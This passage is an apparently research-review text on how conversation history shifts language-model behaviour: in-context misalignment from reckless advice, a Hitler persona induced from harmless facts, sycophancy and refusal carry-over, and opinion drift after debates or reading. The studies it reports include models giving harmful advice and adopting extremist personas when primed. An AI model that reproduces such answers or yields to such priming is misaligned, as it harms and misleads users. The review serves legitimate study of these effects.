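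Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. In one version, the advice appeared as a series of prompts and responses, with an empty slot for the next response. In the other, the same wording appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. They used ten sets of advice for each subject, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, defined as being helpful and harmless.

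When the money advice took the form of responses, 30.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6 per cent when it took the form of documents. With the sports advice, the rates were 32.3 and 0.8 per cent. For example, after advice in response form, the model answered a question about loneliness after a move abroad by recommending cutting off all contact with family and friends back home. After the same advice in document form, it suggested learning some basic phrases of the language.

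Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also checked 35 unrelated to money, danger, health, crime or people in distress. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6 per cent against 1.1 for money and 31.4 against 1.4 for sports. Human raters who did not know which version had produced each answer found a similar gap in a sample of 320. Safe advice of matching length produced no misaligned answers, even with an instruction to continue in the same way.

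The most useful comparison for conversations puts the advice into real chat turns. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in earlier assistant turns or in tool-call results, with or without an instruction to continue the earlier pattern, style and attitude. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to a new set of questions.

| Where the advice appeared | Told to continue | Gemini, money | Gemini, sports | Grok 4.1, money | Grok 4.1, sports |
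|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns | no | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Assistant turns | yes | 52.4 | 45.7 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Tool results | no | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool results | yes | 44.8 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A history of bad replies in the assistant's own turns was thus almost harmless by itself. On the same questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers about 60 per cent of the time when the prompt was a plain-text transcript that ended in an empty slot. With such a transcript, the model is in effect completing a document rather than answering a new question, as it would in a chat. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model must see both harmful behaviour and some cue to continue it before it becomes misaligned. They accept that ordinary instruction following would predict much of this, since a model that obeys an instruction to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

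The effect is also far from general. In a small screening test with 32 answers per condition, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. Various open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between responses and documents, in some cases even with 128 examples.

Misalignment can also fall as more advice is added. In Gemini, the misalignment rate for money advice was about 40 per cent with two to eight examples, but fell to 8 per cent with 64 as refusals became more common. The belief formula cannot produce this fall, because each consistent example can only raise the log-odds. However, Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples for this test, so the fall may be due to the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

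They also looked for an internal cause in gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction in the activations that distinguished one condition, harmful examples with an instruction to continue, from the others, even on new questions. But steering against this direction did not lower the rate of misaligned answers reliably more than steering along random directions did, and steering towards it did not raise the rate.

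### Harmless facts about a known figure

Harmless examples can also have broad effects. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about a person's life, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Each fact was harmless on its own, but together they described Adolf Hitler. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions such as what its name was. The belief formula fitted the curve well. On five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference to many of them.

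In a follow-up, Kim, Berczi and Ududec presented the facts as ordinary conversational turns and tested nine personas in thirteen models. The models adopted the persona in more than half of their answers after three to ten facts. Earlier turns can therefore change answers on subjects they never mention, even if no one tells the model to continue, at least if those turns all point to one person.

This looks like task recognition. The context supplies a few details about a person, and the model fills in the rest from its weights. Negative results from Berczi and colleagues support this reading. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had shifted personas in earlier fine-tuning experiments, but they produced essentially no shift when given in context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that such lists do not correspond to any character that is well represented in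 the training data.

In one experiment, they put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered as Hitler when the question had tags, and stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it had none. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. The character came from training, but the link between tag and character could only have come from the context.

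It is less clear whether the model adopts the character as its own. A reader who put the questions and answers into a single message got replies that discussed the unnamed person instead of speaking as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that personas induced in context are largely role-play. But role-play may affect more than the wording of the answers. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests with a probe trained to distinguish true from false statements using the model's activations. Under historical personas, the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods that people of the time believed than for other falsehoods on the same subjects. Shuffled or neutral facts did not have this effect.

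Berczi and colleagues also argue that examples in context and fine-tuning act on the same underlying belief. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then tried to undo the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the context. These answers recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment when the model had made two passes through the training data, but only 14 per cent after five passes, as one would expect if training shifts the starting belief. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against equating the two. They found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Personas set up through a prompt showed no such trend.

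Personas can also fade during a conversation. *Persistent Personas*, a 2025 evaluation of seven language models, reports that models told to play a character drifted back towards their default behaviour as the dialogue went on. Bigelow and colleagues could not have observed this, because every answer in their conversation histories fitted the persona. In a real conversation, out-of-character replies also become part of the context.

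## What changes when the model's earlier answers are removed

In the persona experiments, researchers wrote the earlier replies, but in an ordinary conversation the model writes them. A change in a later answer may therefore come from the user's messages, the model's own replies or both. Removing the replies while keeping the user's messages can help separate the two effects.

### A task revealed in pieces

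*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 single-message tasks into short pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. The first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt.

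The other tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, describing tables and summarising documents. In most of them another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each version of each task, for more than 200,000 conversations. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

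Average performance fell from 90 per cent when the whole task came in one message to 65 per cent when it was spread in pieces over a conversation. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93 to 46 per cent on database queries and from 97 to 73 per cent on code. The new wording did not cause the drop. When all the pieces came as a list in a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, and Laban and colleagues had already discarded tasks on which the models did much worse with the list.

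When a task came in pieces instead of in one message, the models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, did little to narrow this gap. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's gap was about 3 points when the task came in one message and still about 30 when it came in pieces. Even at that setting, the output varies slightly between runs, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

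This suggests that the early replies cause some of the drop in performance, and that the timing of the first full answer also contributes. On code and maths, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. But this is only a correlation, and tasks that invite an early guess may also be harder.

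A further experiment gives better evidence. After sending the last piece of the task, the user restated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when the same list came in an empty chat. The history therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points, even though the last message contained the whole task. That history included both the user's messages and the model's replies, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible.

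*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, rather than to a loss of ability. An intermediate program that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions recovers much of the lost performance, which supports this explanation. It is compatible with the explanation that premature answers cause the drop, because a premature answer is often a wrong guess about what the user wants.

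### Replies replaced by one word

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the piecewise tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, and then removed the models' replies. All five models still did worse when a task came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

Li and colleagues then took the finished conversations, kept every user message, replaced each reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, with equal weight for each combination of model and task, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95 per cent interval 0.013 to 0.041). The five models had lost 0.186 on average when the task came in pieces, so removing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh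 of the loss.

The small average combines larger gains and losses. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 when its earlier replies were removed, which implies that the other four models gained about 0.07 on average. Scores for calls to software tools rose by 0.223, while those for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because a draft program is worth keeping even when it needs changes. On the four tasks scored as right or wrong, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would have changed on any second attempt, but such chance changes should roughly cancel out in the average because it covers both successes and failures.

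Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the shorter context does not explain most of it. However, the interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have an effect as large as the overall gain of 0.027. A long string of repeated "Acknowledged" is also strange text and may have effects of its own.

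The user's messages stayed the same, although a real user would have reacted to an assistant that only acknowledged them. Some messages may also have lost their meaning, because the simulated user sometimes answers a question from the assistant, and a "yes" is useless once the question is gone. This may have caused part of the harm in the 195 spoiled conversations.

### One reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues also replaced them one at a time. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies, while the user's messages again stayed the same. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 per cent), at least one replacement raised the final score.

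Li and colleagues chose only conversations that had gone badly, so their result does not show that a bad reply spoils nearly two in three of all conversations. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the model had solved the task when given it in one message and failed when given it in pieces; on the other two tasks, its score had dropped by at least 0.10. Because a failed answer on a right-or-wrong task already has the lowest score, that score could only stay the same or improve.

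Each conversation also got about six tries, and one success was enough for it to count. Suppose that the replacements had no effect at all, and that any rerun of a failed conversation had a 15 per cent chance of success. Six reruns would then produce at least one success in

$$1-0.85^6\approx 0.62$$

or 62 per cent of conversations. The 15 per cent is invented. The real figure would come from rerunning the failed conversations without any replacement, and that was not one of the conditions. The large differences between runs in the experiments of Laban and colleagues suggest that chance plays a considerable part.

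On average, 31.5 per cent of single replacements raised the score, 57.6 per cent left it unchanged and 10.8 per cent lowered it. The improvements were concentrated in certain conversations. If they had been spread evenly, about 90 per cent of the conversations would have had at least one. Of the 151 conversations that improved, 100 did so after more than one of the single replacements. Some conversations apparently improve after almost any replacement, as one would expect if the original failure was partly bad luck. Replies near the end mattered no more than earlier ones.

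Li and colleagues tested how repeatable the effects were in 60 of the conversations. In each, they took the replacement with the largest effect and ran it twice more. In 43, all three runs gave the same result as to whether the replacement helped, harmed or did nothing. An effect chosen for its size tends to shrink when repeated, so 43 is a respectable result. But they reran only the edited conversations, so the test does not show how often the unedited ones would also have succeeded.

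They also looked for traces of these effects inside Qwen3-14B. Helpful replacements changed the residual stream at later user messages more than replacements that had no effect, at least in comparisons within the same conversation. They then patched the original activations back in, one layer at a time, to see whether the benefit would disappear. There were signs that it did for descriptions of tables, but the intervals included zero in a second set of conversations. The model's attention to a reply also did not predict whether the reply mattered. If earlier replies act through the kind of compact state that the second reading of "internal algorithm" requires, these measurements did not detect it.

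### Conversations with real users

Piecewise tasks are an extreme case, because every message changes the answer to the same question. In ordinary chats, messages often depend less on each other. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 350 logged conversations of five to ten exchanges between real users and assistants such as ChatGPT. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages again with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer on quality and on whether it stayed on topic.

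The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. Huang and colleagues counted results as equal when the difference was small or statistically unclear.

| History the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User turns and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| User turns, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
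| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Removing the replies lowered answer quality for most of the models, but replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary usually prevented this. The summaries also made new answers about a quarter shorter. Huang and colleagues found that models given the full replies tended to repeat material they had already covered.

GPT-5 classified 36.4 per cent of user turns after the first as self-contained, meaning they could be answered without the history, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5 per cent gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1 per cent referred back without such feedback ("Reflect on your response"). Removing the model's earlier replies made little difference for self-contained turns. For the other two groups, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did better with the replies, although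 GPT-5 rated the answers without them higher in roughly 40 per cent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 per cent for GPT-5.2. An average over all turns therefore understates the effect of earlier replies on answers to messages that refer to them.

In this main test, the replies in the history came from the logs, so a different model had usually written them. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each model's own replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B then did better when those replies were removed, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better when they were kept. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, whether removing the replies helps depends on the model.

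These results all depend on GPT-5's judgements. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality, which is reassuring but a small sample. GPT-5 also saw the whole conversation, including replies that the tested model had not received, so it may have favoured answers that fitted those replies. When it saw only the user's messages, answers written without the earlier replies often did about as well as those written with them. The DeepSeek model's better results without its earlier replies also depended on the judging, since the full history did slightly better when GPT-5 saw only the final answers and not the reasoning. A judge's preference also doesn't measure correctness. On 103 of the piecewise maths problems, which have known answers, removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

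### Mistakes that pass from one reply to the next

Huang and colleagues describe several cases in which a model wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. One user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method that reduces data with many dimensions to two. The code measured the distance between data points with the Jaccard index, which compares yes-or-no lists by the entries they share. Two turns later, the user asked for t-SNE, a similar method, instead. The new code also used the Jaccard index when the model had the full history, but used the default distance when the earlier replies were removed.

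Huang and colleagues call this a bug because, they say, the t-SNE routine does not work with the Jaccard index. But according to a comment in the new code, the index was chosen because it suits yes-or-no data, and the user had changed the method but not the data. The setting clearly came from the earlier reply, but it is less clear that carrying it over was a mistake. A literary example is less ambiguous. Qwen3-4B had wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators. When the user next asked for an abstract of an essay that mentioned neither book, the model included both if it could see its earlier reply, and neither if that reply was removed.

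Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found such harmful carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14 per cent. Most often, the reply continued the previous task despite a new instruction. Huang and colleagues then replaced all earlier replies with random encyclopedia text or code of the same length, and Haiku no longer found carry-over in any of the cases they retested. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies causes the carry-over, not their length. They are probably right, but the result was almost guaranteed, because Haiku was looking for errors that came from earlier replies and the random text contained nothing relevant to carry over. The result also doesn't show that the new answers were better.

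*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wrong answers in the context lower accuracy. Eleven reasoning models attempted problems in maths, science, code and puzzles, either from scratch or after reading one or two incorrect solutions, which they were told to check first. The incorrect solutions usually lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52 to 18 per cent on one set of competition problems after reading a single incorrect solution. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed on that set but fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent on the next year's problems. The test included only problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so the average loss over all problems might be smaller.

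Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong and warned against copying it. The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, helps explain why. One can draw each expression as a tree and compare two expressions by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the models' new solutions were closer to the wrong one than solutions from scratch were, because they kept some of its structure. A user who replies "no, that's wrong" may run into the same problem, because the wrong answer stays in the context along with the correction.

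The wrong solutions in this experiment came from a few of the open models and appeared as drafts in the prompt, not as earlier assistant turns. A draft can therefore mislead a model that did not write it. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its latest answer, while taking a majority vote among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

Removing a model's earlier answers can stop it repeating an error, but does not always solve the task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models that had to revise a text to an exact length and kept missing it in the same direction. The models continued from the same point with or without all their earlier drafts and the feedback on them. Without this history, the share of edits in the right direction was 25 to 33 percentage points higher in the two models tested. In a smaller trial with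 60 cases from several tasks, removing the history raised the share that escaped the repeated error from 10 to 67 per cent, but no more than 5 per cent ended in success. Earlier refusals can similarly lead a model to keep refusing.

### The same last message with three histories

Anyone with API access to a model can run a simple version of these experiments. They can send the same last message with the full history, with only the user turns, and with no history, a few dozen times each, and count how often the answer has a feature chosen in advance. In the version with only the user turns, a short neutral reply should replace each assistant turn. The full-history version also needs fresh runs, because if an unusual answer prompted the test, using that answer as the baseline will make any edit look effective.

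Suppose a user asks for summaries of five news articles. The first message asks for the present tense, and each later message contains only an article. The assistant ends each of the first four summaries with a line beginning "Why it matters", which the user never requested. The fifth article uses British spelling. The invented counts below show how many of 50 summaries have each feature.

| Feature of the fifth summary | Full history | User turns only | Last message alone |
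|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense | 47 | 41 | 9 |
| "Why it matters" line | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| British spelling | 48 | 49 | 47 |

The model uses British spelling nearly every time when given the article alone, so the history is not necessary to produce it. The history might still affect the spelling if the article's own spelling were less distinctive.

The user's request in the first message is nearly enough by itself to produce the present tense. The replies may add a little, but the difference between 47 and 41 could also be chance, since the 95 per cent interval for this 12-point gap runs from about zero to 25. The replies alone might also have been enough, because four summaries in the present tense are a strong pattern. A fourth version, with the real replies but without the user's request, would test this.

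The closing line depends on the earlier replies. It appears in 45 of 50 summaries with those replies and 5 of 50 without them. In log-odds, these are 2.2 and −2.2 nats, so the replies contribute about 4.4 nats. Since the model sometimes adds the line without earlier examples, it may have appeared in the first reply by chance, and later replies may have repeated it because it was already there. Another run of the conversation might never have contained it. A small accident like this can make two runs of the same conversation differ much more than two answers to a single message.

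A claim about the model in general needs many conversations and several different last messages, because fifty runs of one conversation only show how the model behaves in that conversation. The neutral reply can also distort the result. A model that sees "Acknowledged" four times may start to answer in the same way, so a second wording is worth trying. If the user's messages respond to questions in the replies, the conversation will be partly unintelligible without those replies, and a drop in performance will show little about how the model uses its earlier answers.

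Like any edit to the history, this test cannot show whether the model is copying the last line of the previous summary or has inferred a house style for news summaries. Changing the last message can help a little. If the user sends a recipe instead of an article and the line still appears, the model is probably not applying a rule limited to news.

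## Refusals, errors and opinions that carry over through a session

An assistant that adds an unrequested line to one news summary often adds it to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether more serious behaviour also repeats. They looked at refusals, false answers and sycophancy, which means giving the answer the user seems to want rather than the accurate one.

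The experiments used three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and two sets of questions for each behaviour. Trivia questions could produce false answers, and harmful or dubious requests could produce refusals. In the sycophancy questions, the user proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees. In one set the user claims expertise but is wrong, and in the other the user claims to be usually wrong but is right. In the second set, a model counts as sycophantic if it doesn't clearly agree.

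For each model and set, Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, where a turn is a question and its answer. Unlike in the persona experiments, the history consisted mainly of the model's own answers, because the researchers wrote only a sample exchange at the start. They labelled the answers by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". When they checked 900 answers by hand, about 6.5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

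### The trace of a two-state chain

Simhi and colleagues treat each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−). The trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

$$\mathrm{Tr}=P(+\mid+)+P(-\mid-)=1+P(+\mid+)-P(+\mid-).$$

Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of the time after a refusal and 30 per cent of the time after an answer. It then answers 70 per cent of the time after an answer, so the trace is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If it refuses 60 per cent of the time whatever it did before, the trace is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The excess over 1 is therefore how much more often the behaviour occurs when it has just occurred than when it has not, which in the first example is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points.

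| Question set | Three open models, average | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | not tested | not tested |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | not tested | not tested |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

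Refusals repeat the most by this measure. Simhi and colleagues left refusals out for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because the companies filter some requests before they reach the model. A hundred conversations contain about 1,900 steps from one turn to the next. If those steps were independent, chance could move a trace by about 0.05. Only four of the eight results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore clearly above 1.

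Simhi and colleagues also see strong carry-over in some of the separate probabilities. On Natural Questions, for example, the models answered falsely 74 per cent of the time after a false answer. But they got most of these questions wrong, and answered falsely 62 per cent of the time even after a correct answer, so only the difference of about 12 points could be due to the previous turn.

### Questions that resemble their neighbours

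Even that difference may not come from the conversation history. Simhi and colleagues made the conversations coherent by ordering the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model might then refuse twice in a row only because the two requests were similar.

This alone could produce traces as high as those for refusals. Suppose half of the requests are about weapons and half are for rude jokes. A model that cannot see the history refuses 90 per cent of the weapons requests and 10 per cent of the jokes. If neighbouring requests always share a topic, a refused request was about weapons with probability 0.9, so the model also refuses the next one with probability

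$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

By symmetry, an answer follows an answer with the same probability. The trace is 1.64, although no answer had any effect on the next.

Simhi and colleagues ran two tests that bear on this. In the first, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones no longer resembled each other. In the second, they held the question fixed and varied what came before it. For this test they cut the pool to 200 questions, so that the same question would come up in several conversations with Llama, and used only questions that had appeared after both preceding states. Each sum in the last column adds the two probabilities they published for that set. The two rows of their published table seem to be swapped, which does not affect the sums.

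| Question set | Similar neighbours | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

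Shuffling removed most of the dependence. Simhi and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over only while a conversation stays on one topic. That is possible, but we would also expect the shuffled result if the similarity of the questions had caused most of the repetition. The pattern also disappeared when two topics alternated, and either explanation could account for that result too.

The fixed-question test can separate the two explanations better, and it leaves an excess of 3 to 20 points, compared with 12 to 59 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the main figures average three models. Simhi and colleagues don't give intervals or say how many questions the test included. Questions that a model always answers the same way probably show less dependence than these.

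What remains is a modest tendency to repeat, clearest for sycophancy and for refusals on SORRY-Bench, and close to nothing for false answers.

History can also change an answer without making it more like the previous one. The models always picked the most probable token, so apart from small numerical differences, different answers to the same question must come from different histories. Depending on the set, Llama gave mixed answers to between 9 and 33 per cent of the repeated questions when neighbouring questions were similar, and to between 8 and 25 per cent when the questions were shuffled. History therefore affected many answers even in the shuffled conversations, where there was little overall tendency to repeat.

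### An angle that does not hold the model in place

*Old Habits Die Hard* describes a "trap" in the model's activations. Simhi and colleagues took the residual stream at the first token of each answer, averaged it separately for answers with and without a behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for false answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). They suggest that a wide angle makes it harder for the model to leave its current behaviour.

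The shuffled conversations count against this. Shuffling hardly changed the angles (from 67 to 69 degrees in Llama on SORRY-Bench), but it reduced the traces to near 1. A wide angle shows that the model represents refusals and answers very differently, which is unsurprising at the first token, since many refusals start with the same few words. It doesn't show that the conversation has put the model in a state that later answers depend on, as the second reading of "internal algorithm" requires. Simhi and colleagues say that their results do not demonstrate causality.

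### The same item after a run of verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) avoids the problem of similar neighbours. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items, judging whether a program was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges, in which the verdicts were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran every condition ten times, including the one with no history, to measure how much verdicts also vary by chance. When an item came alone, the ten verdicts agreed 96.9 per cent of the time on average.

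With a conversation history, the most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. The probability of a verdict shifted by about 5 points on average. The average shift was 13.5 points for items on which a model's verdicts already varied a lot without a history, and 4.1 points for items on which they never varied. Fifty exchanges had no more effect than five, whereas in the persona experiments the answers kept changing over dozens of exchanges.

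The direction in which the verdicts moved is less certain. Temkit concludes that they moved towards the majority of the earlier verdicts, with an additional pull towards "no" after any history. But Temkit defines the bias score as positive when verdicts move towards the majority, and the average score after mostly "no" histories was −0.113. Taken literally, this score means the models said "no" about 11 points *less* often after those histories.

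A separate test of token probabilities gave a similar result. When judging the programs, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B were more likely to say "yes" after either kind of one-sided history than with no history. Contrast could explain this, since a borderline program may look better after a series of terrible ones. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that models repeat their earlier verdicts.

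### Opinions before and after a debate or a book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied opinions rather than verdicts on separate items. They asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled the context, and then repeated the question.

Two of the activities were conversations with another model. In a debate, both models defended their own view. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a given technique, such as facts or appeals to empathy. The questions were 30 safety queries that one model would answer and the other would refuse, and 30 moral dilemmas on which the two models disagreed. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether street artists whose permits are delayed by a backlog may perform with loudspeakers and projections.

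In the other two activities, which involved no deliberate persuasion, the model either read and summarised a political text of up to 80,000 words or researched the text on the web. Geng and colleagues used 14 texts, half conservative and half progressive, and 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and rent control.

They measured stated opinions by asking the model to choose between two statements, and sometimes also to give a rating from 0 to 100. They measured actions by asking the model what it would do in a given situation, or by giving it software tools and a task. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which opinion the action implied. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

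| Activity | GPT-5, opinion | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, opinion | Claude Sonnet 4, action | Grok 4, opinion | Grok 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

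The debate figures are high partly because Geng and colleagues wanted dilemmas without an obviously correct answer, and a model that slightly prefers one option can easily switch to the other. Still, the shift in GPT-5's rating was large, about 29 points away from its initial side on the 0-to-100 scale after a debate. Some of the changes on safety queries may also have been improvements. Claude often refused these queries, and Geng and colleagues note that its refusals tended to convince the other model that a query was harmful.

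How much a model's stated opinions changed after reading depended heavily on the text. Grok 4 changed 51 per cent of its stated opinions after reading *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme, but 14 per cent after reading Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. The models mostly held progressive opinions to begin with, so conservative texts had more opinions to change.

In debates, Claude's actions changed more often than its opinions, while GPT-5's changed less often. Geng and colleagues conclude that opinions and actions are partly misaligned, but the action tests may be too crude to show this. In one test, the model plays a border official deciding whether to admit a French business traveller with missing documents. The judge counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official might deny entry in that case whatever their opinion on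 immigration. In the street-artist dilemma, a model proposed allowing the performance with noise limits, a curfew and marshals. The judge counted this as support for the artists, but a slightly stricter compromise might have counted against them.

### Answers that change when simply asked again

Geng and colleagues do not report how often the answers would have changed without any activity in between. They test whether the average share of opinions that changed after reading is greater than zero. This share cannot be negative, so any randomness in the answers pushes it above zero, and a significant result is weak evidence that the text had an effect.

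The figures themselves give some idea of the noise. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political opinions after research, less than one answer in 51. Unless research somehow steadies its answers, asking GPT-5 the same survey question twice must produce few changes, so most of the 13.5 per cent after reading is probably real. (The figures for individual texts average 10.4 per cent, which leads to the same conclusion.)

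The changes in actions are more doubtful. GPT-5 changed about 10 per cent of its actions whether it had read a text or researched it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 25 per cent. If the content mattered much, reading 80,000 words of it would probably have more effect than collecting short notes about it. These figures may mostly reflect how much the action test's results vary when it is simply repeated. Noise is a poor explanation for Grok 4's results, however, because it changed between 59 and 70 per cent of its actions after four of the conservative texts.

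The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Geng and colleagues report that reading consistently moved stated opinions towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not do. However, the two measures of opinion sometimes gave different results. After the progressive texts, Grok 4 changed 14 to 28 per cent of its choices between two statements, but its average ratings moved by no more than 1.2 points.

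*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the missing control. The researchers ask a question and follow it with four neutral requests to elaborate. For comparison, they ask the same question five times, each in an empty chat. If answers vary more within the conversation than between the empty chats, the excess can count as drift. The researchers ran only 15 questions per model through the full conversation, so the design is more useful than the data.

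The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models made the same persuasion judgements three times. Between any two runs with the same prompt, up to 7.2 per cent of GPT-5.5's judgements differed, and up to 29 per cent of MiniMax-M2.5's. If noise of this size affected the experiments by Geng and colleagues, it could account for many of the changes after research, but not for GPT-5's 54.7 per cent after a debate.

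### Arguments with newer models

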